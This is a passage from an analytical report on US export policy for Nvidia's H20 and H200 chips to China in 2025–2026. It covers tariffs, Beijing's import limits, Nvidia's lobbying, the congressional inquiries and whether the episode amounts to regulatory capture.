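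Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, a refund called drawback, but Trump's proclamation forbids it here. Pillsbury points to another possible way to avoid the duty. Companies can sometimes import goods duty-free under a temporary bond if they only want to test them before re-exporting them.

The tariff is easier to defend in court than the 15% payment, because the constitutional ban covers taxes on exports, not imports. An export charge would have been even riskier legally for the H200 than for the H20, since the H200 is shipped from the United States. But the tariff serves the stated purpose of Section 232 rather badly, because it exempts the foreign chips that the United States depends on and taxes the ones that will soon leave the country.

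The 25% tariff probably raised far more money than the H20 arrangement. A 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 25, 2026 would come to about $600 million, if the declared import value was close to the sale price and Nvidia used no exemption. The government's share under the H20 arrangement would have been about $9 million. Nvidia said in August that its H200 shipments were lowering its overall profit margin, which suggests it was not passing the whole tariff on to its customers.

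### Beijing's restrictions

Beijing had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. Media reports said it had blocked imports while officials investigated alleged "backdoor features", or hidden ways to tamper with the chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In November 2025 Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for large H20 orders that never came, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. It was hard to tell from the H20 alone whether Chinese companies did not want the chip or were afraid to buy it.

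By January 2026 Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, whose combined computing power the Institute for Progress compares to that of one laboratory the size of OpenAI. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and made roughly 250,000 more by early March, when it reportedly halted production to wait for Beijing to approve imports. Reuters reported in May that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

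Beijing let in only some of the chips. The technology publication The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for running models. By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong.

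Sales rose during 2026 but remained a small share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the quarter to July 26, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped these shipments.

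The stock in Hong Kong appears to fit within the 50% cap. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips should count as exports whether or not Beijing admits them to the mainland. Under the cap, Nvidia can export 600,000 H200s only if it ships at least 1.2 million to American customers. If those customers had received about 1.8 million, as the IAPS figure implies, the cap allowed exports of 890,000, and the Hong Kong stock used about two-thirds of that.

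Chips already on the mainland also count. Press reports put the price of an H200 in China at about $27,000, so $2.4 billion would buy roughly 90,000. Sales in the previous quarter add at most about 33,000 more. That brings the total to about 720,000, which leaves room for some 170,000 more. This assumes that all the chips are H200s exported under licence, that none of those sold are also in the Hong Kong stock, and that the IAPS figure covers only Nvidia's chips and has not changed much since January.

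Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with such a large stockpile. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $16 billion, but the company reported at most $3.3 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China for the six months to late October. Nvidia may still own most of the chips, or it may have sold them to intermediaries that it does not count as Chinese customers. The 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, could also be too high.

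Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export limits, at a list price of over $35 billion. Those orders are evidence against Huang's claim that China would not accept degraded chips. The companies seem willing to buy them, and the Chinese government, not the companies, obstructed sales of the H20.

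Beijing's policy was more selective than a ban. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes a camp in China that wants to buy the best chips available to avoid falling further behind the United States, and cites a Chinese newspaper's report that chips such as the H100 and H200 are still favoured for training. Beijing's reported instructions gave that camp some of what it wanted, while keeping the market for chips that run models largely for Chinese chipmakers. Huang hoped that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, and Beijing seems to have limited the sales to prevent that dependence.

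This also makes the January forecasts look too high so far. If Beijing admits only 200,000 H200s, they would add about 50% to 56% to the baseline that the think tanks' figures imply, instead of 250%. But another 600,000 are in Hong Kong, so Beijing could quickly admit more if it changed its policy.

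## Nvidia's influence in Washington, the inquiries of late 2026 and the charge of capture

Whether Nvidia captured American chip policy depends on how Washington came to allow the sales, not on what Beijing did with the chips afterwards. Some of the evidence is public because US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter.

### What Nvidia spent, and whom it spoke to

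Nvidia spent little on lobbying until 2025. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, puts Nvidia's spending at $640,000 in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025. The table adds a half-year figure from Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, Nvidia's first-quarter filing (Nvidia, 2026) and a second-quarter figure from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Amounts marked "about" were calculated by subtracting one published total from another.

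| Period | Nvidia's reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| December 2022 to December 2023 | about $0.6 million |
| 2024 | $0.64 million |
| January to June 2025 | $1.6 million |
| July to December 2025 | about $3.4 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million |

Nvidia spent about two-thirds of its 2025 lobbying money in the second half of the year. That spending therefore explains little about the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule in May or the promise of H20 licences in mid-July, though it may have helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act in December. Nvidia was far from the biggest spender. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, and Microsoft, which supported the GAIN AI Act, spent $10.1 million. Anthropic, which wants tighter limits on chip sales, spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia did. These totals cover every subject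 a company lobbies on, so they don't show how much each company spent lobbying on chips.

In its lobbying report for early 2026, Nvidia named three chip bills. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check the location of exported chips, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales to China, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented computing power. Nvidia did not have to say whether it supported or opposed them. It lobbied both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the National Security Council, among others. Four of its five listed lobbyists had worked in government, including a former legislative director for Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committee that oversees export controls.

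CBS News reported a larger figure in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). According to CBS, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. He helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member.

This figure probably includes Nvidia's own total, so adding the two would count that spending twice. The association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS report. Nvidia's spending brings that to about $6.8 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the remaining $3.7 million in the disclosures. It may come from other years or other companies.

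Nvidia has also reportedly pledged $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. That is about five times its reported lobbying spending for 2025, which does not include the pledge. The sum is still trivial for Nvidia, at less than 0.03% of its data-centre revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Any benefit to the company would come from the goodwill of Trump, who has decided much of chip policy himself.

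Three unnamed people told CBS that Teter spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Few companies can reach the commerce secretary that often, though any company with pending licence applications has ordinary reasons to call his department. Huang also has a formal role as a member of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government.

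### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a businesswoman suspected of spying for China and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore. Trump had said earlier that week that the FBI was investigating. Nvidia's board rejected Jensen Huang's first offer to return, then reinstated him on November 23 (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*). Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do".

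Nvidia said the decision followed input from "senior levels" of the government, according to AFP's *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026). Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board.

In this episode the White House influenced Nvidia, which is the reverse of capture. But it complicates the inquiries, because the FBI and the Commerce Department both answer to a president who wanted Huang back in charge of the company they may have to investigate.

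The administration also tightened controls that month. BIS's rule of November 19 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The operators of these data centres are Nvidia's customers, so the rule could reduce Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia also announced in November that it had stopped shipping H200s and its other licensed Hopper chips to China. Beijing was still withholding import approval for the stock in Hong Kong. The sales Huang had worked for had stopped within a year of Trump's announcement, although Washington had not restored the ban.

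In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill. If those controls pass, BIS will not be able to loosen them on its own.

### Smuggling and Nvidia's answers

House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said chip smuggling and remote access had put national security at risk and demanded that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, attributed Huang's mistakes to arrogance. Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board.

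Smugglers have brought Nvidia chips into China. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Huang told Scott that he too believed smuggling was happening. But as of early December 2026, no court or agency had publicly found that Nvidia itself had broken the export rules.

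The senators were most interested in Megaspeed. Huang said in his written statement that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still looking into it. He also said that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information, and that he was confident Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it suspected of passing them on to China.

Huang's denial covers only what Nvidia believed. Under the export rules, ignoring warning signs can also count as knowledge, and the denial leaves open whether Nvidia's staff saw such signs and failed to act on them. Investigators would need the company's records on Megaspeed to find out.

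Huang said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, a board committee on export controls, and software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. These measures may reduce future diversion, but they provide little information about past sales.

The most serious allegation is that Lutnick and his deputies obstructed investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling. It comes from unnamed insiders in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), one of whom says that cases "died inside Commerce". CBS reported that department investigators then turned to the FBI. However, officials can drop a case for good reasons, such as weak evidence. The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17, and a White House official said he would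 testify. Senior Democrats on two other committees opened their own investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

### What would count as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few companies gain a lot while each voter loses too little to notice. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farms used many trucks and where trucks threatened the railways less, as he expected if states served the interests with the most at stake.

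Nvidia only partly fits this account. Stigler mainly had in mind industries that want rules to keep out competitors, but Nvidia wanted fewer rules. It also faced opponents with money of their own, including Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out a more demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Policy must shift repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended the shift and acted to cause it. The charge of capture fails if the new policy served the public at least as well as the old one, if the industry did not gain, or if officials would have done the same without its efforts. The test also covers how officials apply the rules, so blocking smuggling cases to protect Nvidia could be capture even if every published rule were sound.

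It is hard to define the public interest without assuming the answer, but Congress's 2018 export control law offers a reasonable standard. It directs the government to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential in ways that harm US security, but it also says that technological leadership requires American companies to be competitive in global markets. Huang's argument therefore rests on a real aim of the law. Judging the charge of capture fairly requires determining whether officials had good grounds to think that the gain in competitiveness outweighed the added risk.

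### The three decisions

The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 is the weakest example of capture. Nvidia publicly said it wanted the withdrawal, which is enough to show intent and action. But many others wanted it too, and the effect on the public interest was mixed, because the withdrawal removed a burdensome rule along with its limits on smuggling and rentals. BIS is easier to criticise for taking eighteen months to replace those limits than for dropping the rule.

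The case is stronger for the H20. In July the government promised licences, though it had given no public reason to think that the danger it cited in April had passed. By its own earlier judgement it was accepting more risk, and it needed a benefit large enough to justify that. Nvidia clearly gained, and Huang had lobbied Trump in person, but Trump might have reversed the ban anyway to get rare-earth magnets from China.

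The H200 decision comes closest to passing the test. The chip is far more powerful than the H20, so the added risk was larger. Beijing later admitted few of the chips, but this does little to help the administration's case because officials could not count on it when they decided. BIS added safeguards, but think tanks estimated that its volume cap still allowed enough exports to more than triple China's projected computing power. Huang had also discussed export controls with Trump five days before the announcement.

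Critics of the sales emphasise the timing of Huang's meetings with Trump. At the hearing, Warren asked why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of security, according to Hendrix's transcript. Several of the sharpest critics are Republicans, so partisanship does not easily explain the charge. But Huang meets Trump often, so some meetings will fall shortly before decisions that favour him by chance. The Mar-a-Lago dinner in April came only days before the government banned the H20, which is evidence against influence if the July and December meetings are evidence for it.

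The continued bar on Blackwell chips is better evidence against complete capture, because it shows that the cabinet members who opposed Blackwell sales still had some power. It does not rule out partial capture, since a company can shift policy a long way without getting its best product approved.

### Other explanations

Bargaining with Beijing explains the H20 reversal fairly well. The White House linked the reversal to magnets. In the same month, Washington lifted the restrictions on selling chip-design software to China that it had imposed in May during the trade dispute. Nvidia does not sell that software, so its lobbying is unlikely to have caused that change. The administration was evidently willing to trade away technology controls for reasons unrelated to Nvidia.

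Bargaining explains the H200 decision less well. Trump said he had told President Xi Jinping about it and that Xi had responded positively, but Trump announced no Chinese concession in return. Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Chinese leaders might still have valued the right to buy them, or the precedent of a looser limit, but they do not seem to have wanted the chips enough to make major concessions for them.

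Officials' own beliefs are probably the more important alternative explanation for the December decision. If David Sacks and Trump believed that a ban would help Huawei, they might have made the same decision even if Nvidia had lobbied less. The government treated AMD's chips the same way each time, which fits a general belief about American technology better than a favour to one company, although AMD may have benefited from Nvidia's lobbying.

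Sacks had a possible conflict of interest because he and his firm, Craft Ventures, held more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, according to Issue One. But those companies probably buy more computing power than they sell, and sending chips to China could make that power scarcer for them. The investments are a reason to check his advice but do not show that he gave it for money.

The payments, however, suggest that Nvidia was partly a target. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can threaten an industry with costly rules and then collect something for not imposing them, which he called rent extraction. The 15% request that followed the H20 ban and the later tariff on H200s both fit that description. This account and the charge of capture can both be true, because a company may happily pay 25% for access to a market that the government had closed to it.

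### Access, persuasion, capture and corruption

The public evidence that Nvidia had access is very strong. Huang met Trump repeatedly, and nobody disputes that he could put his case to the people making the decisions. But Trump's decisions in April and on Blackwell show that access did not always get Nvidia the policy it wanted.

Proving persuasion requires evidence that Huang's arguments changed officials' minds. Lutnick and Sacks used arguments very similar to his, but Sacks may have held those views already. Notes from before and after the July and December meetings would help, as would testimony about what Trump had planned to do before he spoke to Huang.

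Persuasion can become capture when officials stop testing what an industry tells them. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak describes one form, cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's view because they share its social world or admire its leaders, rather than because the evidence supports it. To show capture, investigators would need to find that officials relied on Nvidia's claims about Huawei without checking them, or overrode intelligence and licensing staff without answering their objections. The safeguards in the January 2026 rule suggest that BIS took at least some objections seriously. Proof that Commerce leaders stopped sound smuggling cases to protect Nvidia would be strong evidence of capture.

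To prove bribery under US law, a prosecutor must show that something of value was given or promised in return for an official act. The benefit can go to someone other than the official, so a donation to a building project could count in principle. Granting an export licence is almost certainly an official act, although the Supreme Court held in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) that merely arranging a meeting is not. By early December 2026, the public record contained a reported pledge to the ballroom and a series of decisions that Nvidia wanted, but none of the messages, witnesses or payment records that a prosecutor would need to connect the two.
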